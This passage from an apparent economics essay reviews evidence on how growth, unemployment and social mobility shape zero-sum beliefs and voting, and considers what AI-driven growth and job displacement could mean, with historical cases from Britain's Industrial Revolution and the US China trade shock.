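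The two α terms are baselines. One is set separately for each country in each survey wave, so the researchers compare Koreans, for example, only with other Koreans who answered in the same wave. This removes anything the whole country had in common at the time, such as its culture, a current recession or an odd translation of the question. The other is set for each birth year and removes whatever people born in that year share across the world. The researchers can then compare generations in the same country and test whether one that grew up with unusually fast growth gave less zero-sum answers than we would expect from its age and birth year.

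It did. The estimate of β is −0.372, with a standard error of 0.099, from 91,029 observations. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to −0.18, so chance is an unlikely explanation. G is a decimal, which makes one extra percentage point of growth equal to 0.01:

−0.372 × 0.01 = −0.0037

Someone who grew up with one extra percentage point of growth every year for 20 years tends to score about 0.004 lower on the scale from 0 to 1, or about a thirtieth of one step on the original ten-point scale. That much extra growth would leave average income roughly 22 percent higher at the end of the 20 years.

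Average income rises by about half over 20 years if it grows 2 percent a year, and almost quadruples if it grows 7 percent. On this estimate, the expected difference in zero-sum beliefs between people who grew up with these two growth rates is only 0.019, or a sixth of one step on the answer scale.

The estimate is also too small to explain the American pattern. A fall of four percentage points in formative-years growth would predict a rise of only 0.015 in zero-sum beliefs, but average scores differ by about 0.1 across the American cohorts. Growth for the poorer half may matter much more than average growth, or the four-question index may respond more strongly than the WVS question. Much of the American gap may also be due to age, in which case faster growth would do little to close it.

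*Supplemental Appendix for Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences*, by Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, defines growth using the country where people lived when they took the survey. A Turkish engineer who moved to Germany at 30 would count as having grown up with German growth. Such errors usually weaken an estimate, so the estimated link between early-life growth and zero-sum beliefs could be too low, though probably not by much, because most people in most countries are not immigrants.

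The sample also covers less than half of the people who answered the WVS question. One likely reason is that the World Bank's income series generally starts in 1960 or later, so it has no complete growth record for people born before then. If that is the reason, the international estimate largely leaves out the generation that grew up in the postwar boom, the best-known example of fast and widely shared growth.

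### What else changes when growth does

Comparing people within a country rules out explanations based on permanent national differences, but not those based on events that affected one generation more than another. A civil war, for example, destroys incomes, and children who live through it also learn that one group's victory is another's defeat. These children would have experienced low growth and would hold zero-sum beliefs, even if the economy had no effect on those beliefs.

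Institutions can also make it hard to isolate the effect of early growth on zero-sum beliefs. When the Soviet Union collapsed, incomes fell sharply across much of the region, while well-connected people acquired state property cheaply. A Russian who grew up in the 1990s saw very little growth and also saw people get rich at others' expense. If that person holds zero-sum beliefs, we can't tell from the growth rate which experience led to them.

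Schooling could explain part of the link between growth in early life and zero-sum beliefs. Fast-growing countries usually educate each generation longer than the last, and more educated Americans are generally less zero-sum. Chinoy and colleagues list age and gender among the controls for their growth estimate, but not schooling, war or the quality of institutions. Controlling for schooling would not settle the question, though, because growth helps pay for schools. If growth changes beliefs partly through education, that control would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

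Beliefs might also affect growth. Chinoy and colleagues cite theoretical work on how zero-sum thinking and envy influence economic development. If parents stop resenting one another's success, they may work and invest more, and their children may then be raised in a growing economy and adopt their parents' outlook.

Separating age from growth also requires assuming that age affects beliefs in roughly the same way everywhere. If getting older makes people less zero-sum in countries with generous pensions and more zero-sum in countries without them, some of that difference could end up in the growth estimate. Everyone born in the same country in the same year has the same value for growth, so there are far fewer independent comparisons than there are respondents (91,029).

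The growth explanation is still plausible, because the estimate fits the American cohorts and has the sign we would expect from Foster's account of villages without growth. Growing up in a growing economy probably makes people slightly less zero-sum, but some of the −0.372 may be due to peace, schools and honest government.

The data are a limited guide to AI-driven growth for two reasons. First, growth during people's formative years runs from about −5 to 5 percent a year in the researchers' graph, so the data include little or nothing like the rates in the more dramatic AI forecasts. Second, the international estimate uses average income per person, not the income of the poorer half. In many countries the two rose together because growing industries needed workers and paid them more. Average growth may therefore have predicted beliefs only because it usually meant better lives for most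 families. If AI breaks that link, the estimate will no longer describe how average growth affects beliefs.

### Recessions and unemployment

Chinoy and colleagues' method removes the effect of current conditions, because everyone in the same country and wave is living through the same economy. They leave open whether shorter-run experiences during a person's own life also matter. An earlier study, *Economic downturns undermine workplace helping by promoting a zero-sum construal of success* (Sirola and Pitesa, 2017), suggests that they do. Sirola and Pitesa took answers to the same WVS question from 59,694 people in 51 countries between 1995 and 2012 and matched each answer to the unemployment rate in that country and year.

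People gave more zero-sum answers when unemployment was higher. Each percentage point of unemployment went with a rise of 0.05 on the ten-point scale, after controlling for income, education, occupation, social class, religion and other characteristics. Sirola and Pitesa reached the same conclusion when they used changes in GDP, or measured unemployment relative to each country's own average. Unemployment predicted answers better than any of the personal characteristics did, partly because those were all weak predictors. The full model explained about 1.4 percent of the variation in people's answers.

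The researchers then ran experiments to test whether bad economic news could cause zero-sum beliefs. They gave 231 American employees a roughly 500-word article. Half read that the US economy was in a downturn, and half read that it was in an upturn. Both versions used real economic facts. Participants then rated statements such as "When some workers make economic gains, others lose out economically." Those who had read about a downturn averaged 3.48 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.18 for the others.

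Participants also read about a colleague who had misunderstood an assignment. The company would give a bonus for every good proposal, so correcting the colleague wouldn't reduce their own chance of getting one. About 83 percent of those who had read about an upturn said they would help, compared with 67 percent of those who had read about a downturn. Participants' moods did not explain the difference. Sirola and Pitesa accept that one person's success is more likely to come at others' expense when the economy isn't growing, but they argue that people also think this way in situations where it isn't true. An accurate view of a recession could therefore turn into zero-sum thinking in general.

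A second experiment with 212 employees gave similar results. In a final study of 101 freelancers from 47 countries, those who believed their own economy was in a downturn held more zero-sum beliefs and gave less help.

The table puts the main results on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Study | Difference in conditions | Difference in zero-sum answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinoy and colleagues | One extra percentage point of yearly growth for the first 20 years of life | −0.004 |
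| Sirola and Pitesa, international survey | One extra percentage point of unemployment at the time of the survey | +0.006 |
| Sirola and Pitesa, first experiment | Reading about a downturn instead of an upturn | +0.075 |

The experimental result is by far the largest, but participants answered a different set of questions, and did so minutes after reading the article. They may well have returned to their usual views by the next day. Still, like the shopping studies, the result suggests that zero-sum beliefs depend partly on what people are thinking about at the time.

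The unemployment result matters more for AI, because AI could raise growth and unemployment together. In past downturns, growth usually fell as unemployment rose, so it hardly mattered which measure researchers used. Taken at face value, five extra points of unemployment would raise zero-sum beliefs by 0.028, which would more than offset the 0.019 reduction from growing up with five extra points of yearly growth. These figures come from different models and can't be combined with much confidence, but they suggest that people who lose their jobs in a booming economy could become more zero-sum.

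These findings may not replicate. *Economic Conditions Constitute Zero-Sum Beliefs as a Predictive and Classifiable Cognitive Structure* (Jingxuan, Changhao and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the study with Bayesian regression and XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and reports "little evidence supporting the replicability of the original findings." It also concludes that socioeconomic factors shape zero-sum beliefs. These two results are hard to reconcile unless personal circumstances matter and the state of the economy does not.

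The original international analysis has a weakness that could explain such a failure. Unemployment has only one value per country and year, so the study has far less information about it than 59,694 answers would suggest, and the standard error may be too small. The raw correlation between unemployment and zero-sum answers was only 0.02. The experiments don't have this problem, but they involved a few hundred Americans. Bad economic news can plausibly make people more zero-sum for a while, but the size of a real recession's effect is much less certain.

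### Growth and support for the far right

If slow growth makes politics more zero-sum, it should also affect which parties people support. In *Growth and Extremism*, Brueckner and Gruener (2016) studied 16 European countries between 1970 and 2002, using twice-yearly surveys that asked people how they would vote if there were an election the next day. On average, 1.6 percent named a far-right party and 4.1 percent a far-left one.

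When growth in income per person over the previous two quarters was one percentage point lower, support for the far right was about 0.14 percentage points higher, which is almost a tenth of its average support. This estimate allows for permanent differences between countries and for events that affected all of them, such as the end of the Cold War. A country's level of income made no significant difference.

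To check whether growth was the cause, Brueckner and Gruener used changes in the world oil price, which help or hurt countries depending on how much oil they import. Growth changes caused by oil prices also had a significant effect. In their VoxEU column *Global crisis and political extremism*, they describe their results as support for Friedman's view that growth affects the direction in which a democracy develops.

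The relationship varied with inequality. Brueckner and Gruener split the countries into two groups of eight by how close median income was to the mean. In the more equal group, growth that was one percentage point lower was associated with nearly one percentage point more support for the far right. In the less equal group, most of the estimates were not statistically significant. One interpretation is that average growth better reflects the typical voter's income growth in more equal countries. With so few countries, other differences between the groups could explain the result.

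Brueckner and Gruener have another explanation, which doesn't require anyone's beliefs about the economy to change. In their model, an extreme party takes the income of some group and shares it among everyone else. A voter who is safe today gains from this, but risks being in the targeted group tomorrow. Growth makes that risk more costly, because the voter would have more to lose. The model gives an income ŷ below which voters prefer the extreme party:

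ŷ = ȳ × (τ + s / (1 − s)) / (R − 1 + τ)

R = [(1 + δg^α) / (1 + (1 − p)δg^α)]^(1/α)

Here ȳ is average income, τ is the ordinary redistributive tax rate under the extreme party, s is the share of people that party targets, and p is the chance that someone safe now will become a target later. Income grows by a factor of g between the two periods, δ is the weight voters give the future, and α describes how much they value extra income.

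Suppose τ, s and p all equal 0.1, δ = 1 and α = 0.5. With no growth (g = 1), voters with less than 101 percent of the average income support the extreme party. If incomes are going to grow by half (g = 1.5), the threshold falls to 96 percent, so fewer people support the party. If p is zero, however, voters know they will never be targets and have nothing to fear from the party, so R is always 1 and growth has no effect.

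The researchers use this to explain why slow growth had no consistent effect on support for the far left. Far-left parties openly plan to take from the rich, so most voters know which side they would be on. This result counts against the idea that slow growth affects voting through zero-sum beliefs, because people with those beliefs tend to favour redistribution, so far-left parties should have benefited too. Growth might reduce the appeal of parties that set one group against another without changing what voters believe about how people get rich.

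In one version of the analysis, a higher labour share and lower unemployment also went with less support for the far right, even with growth held constant. Neither relationship was statistically significant once Brueckner and Gruener controlled for previous support for these parties, so both are only suggestive. But they raise the worry that an AI boom could increase support for the far right by lowering the labour share, even as output rises.

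Evidence from Germany also suggests that who receives the growth matters. EconPol's *Economic Causes for the Rise of Populism* reports that when the proportion of households living in poverty rises by one percentage point, the far right's vote in federal elections tends to rise by half a point. Poverty can rise while the economy grows if the gains go to other households.

### Fast growth and bitter politics

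Fast growth doesn't guarantee agreement over who gets what. Brazil's economy grew by more than 10 percent a year between 1968 and 1973, under a military dictatorship, while income inequality widened. Iran's economy grew very fast for more than a decade before the revolution of 1979. Politics in both countries involved much more than income, and neither episode has good data on zero-sum beliefs, since the World Values Survey only began in 1981. But both countries' growth rates were closer to those AI forecasters have in mind than any in Western Europe after 1970, and in neither country does conflict over distribution appear to have eased as the economy grew.

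The high zero-sum scores of students in Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea are compatible with the WVS estimate, which compares generations within a country. Taiwanese students could be less zero-sum than their grandparents and still more zero-sum than Czech students. By that estimate, even decades of very fast growth would move a country's average only slightly, so a competitive school system or a long-standing cultural difference could easily outweigh the effect of growth.

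Growth may also do little about some resentments. Equitable Growth's *Populist voters feel a sense of loss that is reshaping democracies* describes "nostalgic deprivation," the belief that one's own group has lost wealth, respect or influence over the past generation. The feeling is widespread in Hungary, Italy and Slovenia. Growth can restore lost wealth, but one group may be able to gain influence only if another loses it. People in a factory town that AI made richer could still resent the cities where the AI companies' owners live, particularly if they no longer had work that anyone depended on.

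## How upward mobility relates to zero-sum beliefs, and what AI could do to it

National growth is only part of what people see as they grow up, because a family can rise in a stagnant economy or stay stuck in a booming one. In the American survey, Chinoy and colleagues found that people whose families had moved up relative to others thought in less zero-sum terms. AI could make most people richer without changing any family's relative position, in which case growth would not give people the experience of moving up.

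### Measuring a family's rise

The researchers asked respondents to compare their household's income with that of other American families, on a five-step scale from "far below average" to "far above average." Respondents then did the same for their own childhood household, their father's and their paternal grandfather's, comparing each with other families in that country at the time. The four answers cover four generations, since the last describes the great-grandparents as adults.

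Mobility is the difference between two answers. Someone who grew up a little below average (step 2) and is now a little above it (step 4) has risen two steps. The researchers estimated

Z = β₁ × (own step − parents' step) + β₂ × (parents' step − grandparents' step) + β₃ × (grandparents' step − great-grandparents' step) + controls + error

where Z is the zero-sum index and the controls include age, gender, education and party. All three moves have to be in the equation because a family that has already reached the top step can't rise any further. A big rise in one generation therefore tends to come before a small rise or a fall in the next, and a regression with only one of the moves understates how much it matters.

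| One step up | Difference in the index | With current relative income held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| From parents to respondent | −0.022 | −0.044 |
| From grandparents to parents | −0.024 | −0.036 |
| From great-grandparents to grandparents | −0.018 | −0.025 |

One step corresponds to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation in zero-sum beliefs. That is small, but it is roughly the difference the international estimate would predict from six extra percentage points of yearly growth throughout childhood. The comparison is imperfect because the two estimates measure zero-sum beliefs differently.

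The right-hand column compares people on the same step today. Suppose two people both describe their income as average, but one grew up in an average household and the other a step below, and their families had moved in the same way before that. The one who rose would score about 0.044 lower on zero-sum beliefs. So being comfortable now doesn't seem to be the only reason people who have risen are less zero-sum.

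The three coefficients in the middle column are nearly equal. A grandparent's rise seems to count about as much as one's own, so the total distance a family has climbed since the great-grandparents matters more than when it climbed.

Few people are likely to know how their great-grandfather's income compared with the neighbours'. The researchers excluded respondents who answered "I don't know," which left 13,131 of about 20,400. Those who did answer may have let their present views affect how they described their family history. A person who feels cheated could remember a more comfortable childhood than they had, or underrate their current position.

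People probably remember jobs better than relative incomes, so Chinoy and colleagues also asked about occupations and scored each one by its typical mid-twentieth-century earnings. Respondents who had risen above their father's occupation again showed less zero-sum thinking, though this check used only 3,405 people and gave less precise results. The father's rise above the grandfather was not clearly related to the respondent's beliefs when occupations were scored by earnings, but it was when they were scored by a broader measure of occupational status.

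As with growth, the beliefs could also have caused the mobility. A grandparent's rise also predicts a respondent's beliefs, and those beliefs can't have caused a rise that happened before the respondent was born. But families may pass down both an optimistic outlook and the success it helped to produce.

### Rising, falling and staying put

Chinoy and colleagues compared respondents with their great-grandparents. Among the 6,816 who had risen, each further step up went with a zero-sum index about 0.023 lower. Among the 2,227 who had fallen, the size of the fall was unrelated to the index. The researchers don't know why the two groups seem to differ, and they call for more research.

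Respondents whose families had risen averaged 0.49 on the index, and those whose families had fallen averaged 0.55. The average for the whole sample was 0.53, so the remaining 4,300 or so, whose families were on the same step as three generations earlier, must have averaged about 0.58, making them the most zero-sum of the three groups.

These are raw averages, and the three groups may differ in age, race and much else. Careless respondents could also inflate the last figure, since anyone who picked the same option for every question would appear to come from a family that had not moved and might also agree with every zero-sum statement. This evidence is too weak to conclude that staying put is worse than falling. But *The Economics of Resentment*, a blog post about an earlier draft of the research, seems right to describe the finding as being about "economic immobility" rather than decline.

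If AI stopped families from moving up or down, people might hold beliefs almost as zero-sum as they would if many families were losing ground. Judging by these averages, preventing falls would do little to make up for the loss of upward mobility.

The effect on average zero-sum belief would still be moderate. If none of the families that rose had done so, and their descendants thought like the group that had not moved, the sample's average would increase from 0.53 to about 0.57, or a fifth of a standard deviation. Based on the estimate for high-income Americans, support for redistribution would increase by less than 0.01. Both figures may be too high because they assume that mobility caused the whole gap between the groups.

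Other evidence suggests that downward mobility does matter. Liu and Stutzer (2024), in *The Role of Social Mobility Experience in Zero-Sum Beliefs*, combined worldwide survey data with data comparing children's education with their parents'. People held more zero-sum beliefs if downward mobility was more likely for their birth cohort and education group. This was true only of men, which Liu and Stutzer attribute to men's concern with status.

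The two results may be compatible. One study used income and the other education, and people may respond to the decline of others like them even if their own family has held its position. Gender could also explain some of the difference. In the American data, with current relative income held fixed, one step up from one's parents was associated with a zero-sum index 0.057 lower among men but only 0.025 lower among women. Chinoy and colleagues estimated the effect of falling for men and women together, so they could easily have missed an effect limited to men in a group of 2,227. The link between rising and less zero-sum thinking is fairly well supported, but the effect of falling remains unsettled.

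The sociologist Musa al-Gharbi gives downward mobility a much larger role. According to the writer Rob Henderson, al-Gharbi argues in *We Have Never Been Woke* (2024) that the disappointed children of wealthy families are the psychological force driving contemporary politics. Such a small group would hardly affect a survey average, but it could have a lot of influence through newspapers, universities and political campaigns. AI could also disappoint its members early, because many of them expect office careers.

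### Growth can raise everyone's income but not everyone's rank

Moving up relative to others is a zero-sum situation. If r is a family's rank, then across a whole population in which each family has one child,

sum of (child's r − parents' r) = 0

so every place that one child gains, another loses. Henderson cites a 2014 study which found that 36.5 percent of American children born into the richest fifth stay there as adults. The other 63.5 percent leave, and children from poorer families take their places. If AI allowed every rich family to keep its position, those places would never open up.

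Absolute mobility, or earning more than one's parents did, has no such limit. In an example with five families, the parents earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, for a total of 200.

| What happens | Children's incomes, in the same order | Earn more than their parents | Rise in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every income doubles | 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 | 5 | 0 |
| No growth, and the order reverses | 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 | 2 | 2 |
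| Total income doubles, and the richest family gets the whole gain | 20, 30, 40, 50, 260 | 1 | 0 |

Growth is the same in the first and third cases, but all the children do better than their parents only in the first. No one rises in rank in either case. Growth alone therefore can't produce the kind of mobility the American survey asked about, and it produces absolute mobility only if many families share in the growth.

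People can lose rank even while they gain skills. People's Policy Project reports that the typical young American with a bachelor's degree earned more than 64 percent of all workers in 1964 but only 55 percent in 2024. Those with only a high school diploma fell from the 49th percentile to the 29th. One reason both groups could fall is that many more young people now have degrees, so graduates are less far ahead of other workers and people with only a diploma are further behind. AI tutors that taught everybody equally well would likewise raise skills without moving everyone up in rank.

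Chinoy and colleagues did not measure absolute mobility directly, so it is unclear from their work whether mobility by itself reduces zero-sum thinking. They lacked mobility data for most countries and looked instead at national income growth, which they treated as a related experience. Growth during childhood had only a small relationship with zero-sum beliefs.

Their mobility figures may, however, capture some absolute gains. About 51 percent of respondents reported that their family had risen since their great-grandparents' time, and only 17 percent reported a fall. If a whole population reported its ranks accurately, the steps up and down would roughly cancel out. Some of the imbalance could come from flattering family stories or from who takes online surveys. But some respondents probably called a great-grandfather poor because he had no electricity or car, even though his neighbours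 had neither. To that extent, part of the reported rise in rank is really economic growth, and an AI boom that raised most families' living standards could have more effect than a strict reading of the question implies.

Immigrants' lower zero-sum scores also fit the idea that absolute gains matter. A nurse who moves from Manila to Chicago may earn several times as much as before and still rank lower among Americans than she did among Filipinos. Immigrants' American-born children also score about 0.03 lower than comparable Americans, but their grandchildren show no clear difference. However, people who already believe they can get ahead without harming anyone may be more likely to emigrate.

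Wider gaps between families could offset the effect of absolute gains on zero-sum thinking. In the first row of the table, every child is twice as rich as their parents, but the gap between the poorest and richest families has grown from 40 to 80. Davidai (2023) argues that perceiving high economic inequality leads people to see economic success as zero-sum, whether or not it is. A family whose income had doubled might therefore think in more zero-sum terms if it paid more attention to how far it was from the richest families than to how much it had gained.

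### The argument that AI will make existing wealth decisive

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Drago and Laine (2025) predict that AI will end social mobility. They expect capital, including money, to matter more than ever, and they call the common expectation that money will matter less once AI can do nearly everything "exactly backwards".

They begin by arguing that a rich investor today can buy a factory much more easily than a brilliant engineer's best work. Talent is rare, people without it have trouble recognising it, and talented people often care more about their own projects than about pay. Investors therefore give large sums to founders who have ideas but no money, and some of those founders become rich and powerful.

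An AI system that outperformed the best engineer would remove these obstacles. Anyone who could pay for the computing power could run as many copies as they wanted, on whatever work they chose. Investors would no longer need penniless founders, because a fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies itself. Drago and Laine expect something similar in the sciences, where AI improves quickly because answers are easy to check, and in intellectual life, where there could be so many AI-written ideas that any one person's go unnoticed. They think politics might be among the routes least affected, because most people will probably want human politicians.

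AI could close ordinary careers at the entry level first. Drago and Laine describe large office-based firms as pyramids that hire many juniors each year, train them on simple tasks and promote some of them. In their example, an AI system that does a junior employee's work faster and better costs $10,000 a year. The firm can benefit without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer beginners. In their account, as the systems improve, entry-level hiring stops, a recession or a bad quarter prompts layoffs, and automation moves up toward the executives. Existing employees keep their jobs for a while, but young people without money or connections lose the usual way in.

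A simple calculation shows why wages matter so much for catching up. If a person starts with wealth W₀, earns a return r, reinvests all of it and also saves an amount s from their pay each year, then after T years they have

W = W₀ × (1 + r)^T + s × [(1 + r)^T − 1] / r

Suppose an heir starts with $1 million and lives off other income, while a worker starts with $10,000 and saves $20,000 a year. With a 5 percent return, after 30 years the heir has $4.3 million and the worker almost $1.4 million, so the heir has gone from 100 times richer to about 3 times richer. If the worker has no wages to save, both fortunes grow at the same rate and the heir is still 100 times richer, even though the worker's wealth has more than quadrupled. Higher returns also make it harder to catch up. At 15 percent, the heir would end up 7 times richer than a worker who saved $20,000 every year.

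In Drago and Laine's best case, society resembles a much richer but more unequal Norway. Everyone lives well on the proceeds of AI, but hardly anyone can change their social position, and someone might be powerful because an uncle once worked at OpenAI. Drago and Laine also expect countries to admit fewer immigrants once economies no longer need workers, which would close the route to upward mobility that some of the least zero-sum Americans took.

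People in such a society would have good reason to doubt that hard work gets people ahead. *Zero-sum beliefs, political views, and life satisfaction in a rich country* (Liu and Stutzer, 2025) used survey data from more than 11,000 people in Switzerland and found that those with stronger zero-sum beliefs had less faith in meritocracy and in the idea that gains at the top trickle down. The study can't show which belief comes first. But if people in a rich country lost faith in meritocracy because it had disappeared, more of them might well conclude that the rich are rich at their expense.

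### How people might still rise

Drago and Laine's prediction depends on AI that can do almost all paid work better or more cheaply than people. They accept that present-day AI has made it easier to start a company and enter a new field. Someone with a business idea but little money once had to pay a programmer, a lawyer and a bookkeeper before having any customers. If AI can do most of that work for a small fee, having little money is less of a handicap. AI could therefore increase mobility for as long as founders still need to supply the idea and the direction.

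But her richer competitors can buy more of the same services. Cheap expertise helps her rise only if success depends on something other than money and AI, such as customers' trust or knowledge of a neighbourhood. Drago and Laine themselves suggest that taste, local knowledge and long-term planning could give human chief executives an advantage for years. Even if that advantage disappeared, cheap medical advice, legal help and teaching would make poorer families better off in absolute terms.

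Permanent ranks are also less certain than the calculation above suggests. Heirs spend money, divide estates and make bad investments, and competition among owners of similar AI systems could push down their profits. Some families would still rise and others fall, but mainly through luck and their choice of investments, and few people could rise this way without some wealth to begin with.

Wider ownership would address that problem directly. If a government gave the heir and the worker in the example $100,000 each at the start, the heir would be 10 times richer instead of 100 times. Both would then gain from AI's growth, and a smaller gap is easier to close. In a similar spirit, Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that helps people do their work instead of replacing them, and later to give everyone control of AI systems that serve them individually. But equal grants alone would not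 change how families rank by wealth, so they would do more for absolute than for relative mobility.

Governments could also tax inheritances, which would weaken the link between what a family owned when AI arrived and how well off its grandchildren end up. Drago and Laine doubt that governments will do much of this. They rely on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that large reductions have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never from deliberate political choice. They add that governments competing over AI will be anxious to please the owners of capital.

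That history is a weaker objection to preserving mobility than to making everyone equal. Families can still move up and down in a country with large gaps between rich and poor, and an inheritance tax or better access to investment could help preserve that movement without a large reduction in inequality. Voters may also demand more redistribution than Drago and Laine expect. The survey evidence suggests that if blocked careers made people more zero-sum in their thinking, they would also become somewhat more favourable to redistribution. Drago and Laine allow that a new political movement could win such measures, perhaps because people without jobs would have more time for politics.

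Mobility of this kind may not have the same effect on beliefs. The families in the American survey mostly rose in an economy where people got ahead by working, and a farmhand's son who became an engineer could see that his work was useful to others. A family that moved up because of a grant or a lucky investment would not have that evidence that one person's success can benefit everyone else.

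## How politics has responded when growth displaced workers

Workers who lose their jobs to machines usually have a clearer idea of what hurt them than families that never rise economically, and may look to politics for help. Displaced workers did so during the British Industrial Revolution, after Chinese exports surged in the 2000s, and as industrial robots spread through Western Europe. In all three cases, total output grew while particular groups of workers lost. Researchers have good evidence on how these workers rioted, petitioned and voted, but have rarely measured whether the workers' thinking became more zero-sum.

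### Britain's long wait for higher wages

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent and did not grow at all between 1800 and 1830. Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, however, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

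Allen argues that the new technology increased the demand for capital, which raised profits. Owners of capital did most of the saving, so higher profits paid for more factories and machines. The labour share fell from about 60 percent to about half before investment caught up with what the technology required. That happened by the middle of the century, and wages then began to rise along with productivity. This recovery offers some hope that wages would also recover as AI spreads, but only if the new capital still needs workers to run it.

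Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks the gap between output per worker and real earnings was much smaller than Allen estimates. Crafts calculates that Allen's method gives a rise in output per worker of 39 percent, not 46. With newer data, output per worker grew by 15.9 percent between 1770 and 1820, and real earnings by 11.6 percent. The gap then widened, but by 1850 it was small again. Crafts also finds that the labour share rose slightly, from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44.4 percent. Profits took a larger share of income, but mostly at the expense of landowners.

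The two disagree about the labour share largely because they adjust wages for different prices. Workers' living standards depend on the prices of what they buy, while the labour share depends on the prices of what the economy produces. Suppose cloth makes up half of an economy's output but only a fifth of workers' spending, and its price halves while wages and other prices stay the same. The cost of living falls by 10 percent, so wages buy 11 percent more. The average price of output falls by 25 percent, so wages rise by 33 percent relative to output prices. If output per worker also rises by 33 percent, the labour share stays the same, but workers' living standards rise only a third as much as output per worker.

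Something like this happened in Britain as cotton textiles became cheaper. It could happen again if AI made software and legal advice very cheap while rent and food stayed expensive. Workers could keep their share of national income and still feel that they weren't benefiting from the boom.

Even the wage figures are disputed. Crafts cites two recent estimates that put the rise in real earnings between 1780 and 1840 at 35 and 46.5 percent, though he sees no good reason to prefer them. There is more agreement that growth was slow. Output per worker rose by a little under 0.4 percent a year in the 60 years after 1770, so the period is a poor guide to how people behave when an economy is booming and they don't share in the gains.

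### From machine-breaking to Chartism

National averages also hide the groups who lost most. From 1811 the Luddites, textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England, smashed machines that they blamed for lower pay and lost work, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm labourers rioted two decades later. Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019) quotes an estimate of 3,000 riots between the summers of 1830 and 1832, the largest wave of unrest in England since 1700. The labourers mainly destroyed threshing machines, which separated grain from straw, work that had occupied many of them through the winter. They also burned farmhouses and sent landlords threatening letters signed by a mythical Captain Swing.

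Caprettini and Voth's *Rage against the Machines* (2020) found more riots in places where farmers had adopted threshing machines. That alone doesn't show that the machines caused the riots, since farmers who bought them might also have been harsher employers. Caprettini and Voth therefore used the share of heavy soil in each parish to predict adoption, because soil affects whether a machine is worth buying but shouldn't by itself make anyone riot. The results also suggested that the machines were an important cause of the riots.

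Labourers rioted less where they could find other work. Farmers presumably gained from the machines in those places too, so resentment of the farmers' gains can't fully explain the riots. The labourers seem to have reacted largely to what they stood to lose. Voth told the American Economic Association that the more jobs technology destroys, the more important it is to have a welfare system that supports the people affected.

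An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published article's abstract omits this finding, so the finding deserves less weight. If it is right, displaced workers can slow growth as well as protest against it.

Chartism, the mass movement that began in 1838, sought political rights. Its People's Charter demanded the vote for all adult men, a secret ballot, equal constituencies, annual parliaments, pay for members of Parliament and an end to the rule that they must own property. More than three million people signed the 1842 petition. Parliament rejected both this petition and the one from 1839, but all the demands except annual parliaments later became law.

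Some Chartists took up arms, but the movement mainly wanted to join the political system rather than exclude its opponents from it. Stagnant wages were also not its only cause. Chartism drew support from people whom the Reform Act of 1832 had left without a vote and from anger at the harsh Poor Law of 1834, and it was strongest during slumps. So it is hard to know how much of it was a response to growth that workers didn't share.

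### How American voters responded to Chinese imports

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010. American consumers got cheaper goods and the US economy grew for most of the decade, but many factory towns lost their main employers. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, asked how this changed politics in the places it hit hardest. They measured each local labour market's exposure roughly as

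exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × rise in China's share of that industry's US market)

If a fifth of an area's jobs were in furniture, China's share of the furniture market rose by 10 percentage points, and no other local industry faced Chinese competition, the area's exposure would be 2 points. The researchers isolated the part of the increase that came from China's growing capacity to export, because American imports can also change for domestic reasons.

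They then compared areas at the 75th percentile of exposure with areas at the 25th. Between 2002 and 2016, the more exposed areas became about 13 percentage points more likely to elect a conservative Republican to the House of Representatives, though this estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Moderate Democrats lost the most. Republicans' share of the House vote hardly changed, so they seem to have gained seats by winning more of the close races. In presidential elections, the same difference in exposure raised the Republican share of the vote by about one point between 2000 and 2016.

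The political response differed by counties' racial makeup. In counties where most people were non-Hispanic white, conservative Republicans gained. In the other counties, liberal Democrats became 21.5 percentage points more likely to win, with almost all of that gain coming from moderate Democrats. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive."

A longer view makes the shift to the right look less inevitable. Che, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?*, began with elections in 1992 and studied a single policy change. Until 2000, Congress could each year have let tariffs on Chinese goods jump from an average of about 4 percent to about 34 percent. A law passed that year removed the threat. For each industry, the researchers measured exposure as

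tariff gap = tariff if Congress had refused renewal − normal tariff

Counties whose industries had larger gaps were more exposed. In the decade after the law, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure shifted 2.2 points toward Democratic House candidates compared with one at the 25th. By 2016 this advantage had disappeared.

Che and colleagues attribute both movements to what the parties offered. Comparing representatives who had narrowly won their seats, they found that Democrats in the early 2000s were more likely than Republicans to vote for restricting trade. In the 2010s Republicans caught up. Voters in exposed areas therefore appear to have followed whichever party was more willing to protect their jobs. They would have needed to believe only that Chinese competition was hurting them, not that one country's gains generally hurt another.

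That explanation fits the racial divide less well, because white and minority workers who lost factory jobs had the same interest in tariffs. Autor and colleagues suggest that voters may have been competing for public money. Factory closures reduced local tax revenue just as more people needed government support, which made local politics more zero-sum. White voters may have expected conservative Republicans to favour their group, and minority voters may have expected the same of liberal Democrats.

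Hard times may also make people identify more with their nation or ethnic group and less with their class. In one model that Autor and colleagues discuss, people who lose from globalisation become more protectionist but want less redistribution. Zero-sum thinkers in the American survey tended to want more redistribution, so this shift in identity would be a different process from zero-sum thinking, even if it also produced hostility to foreigners.

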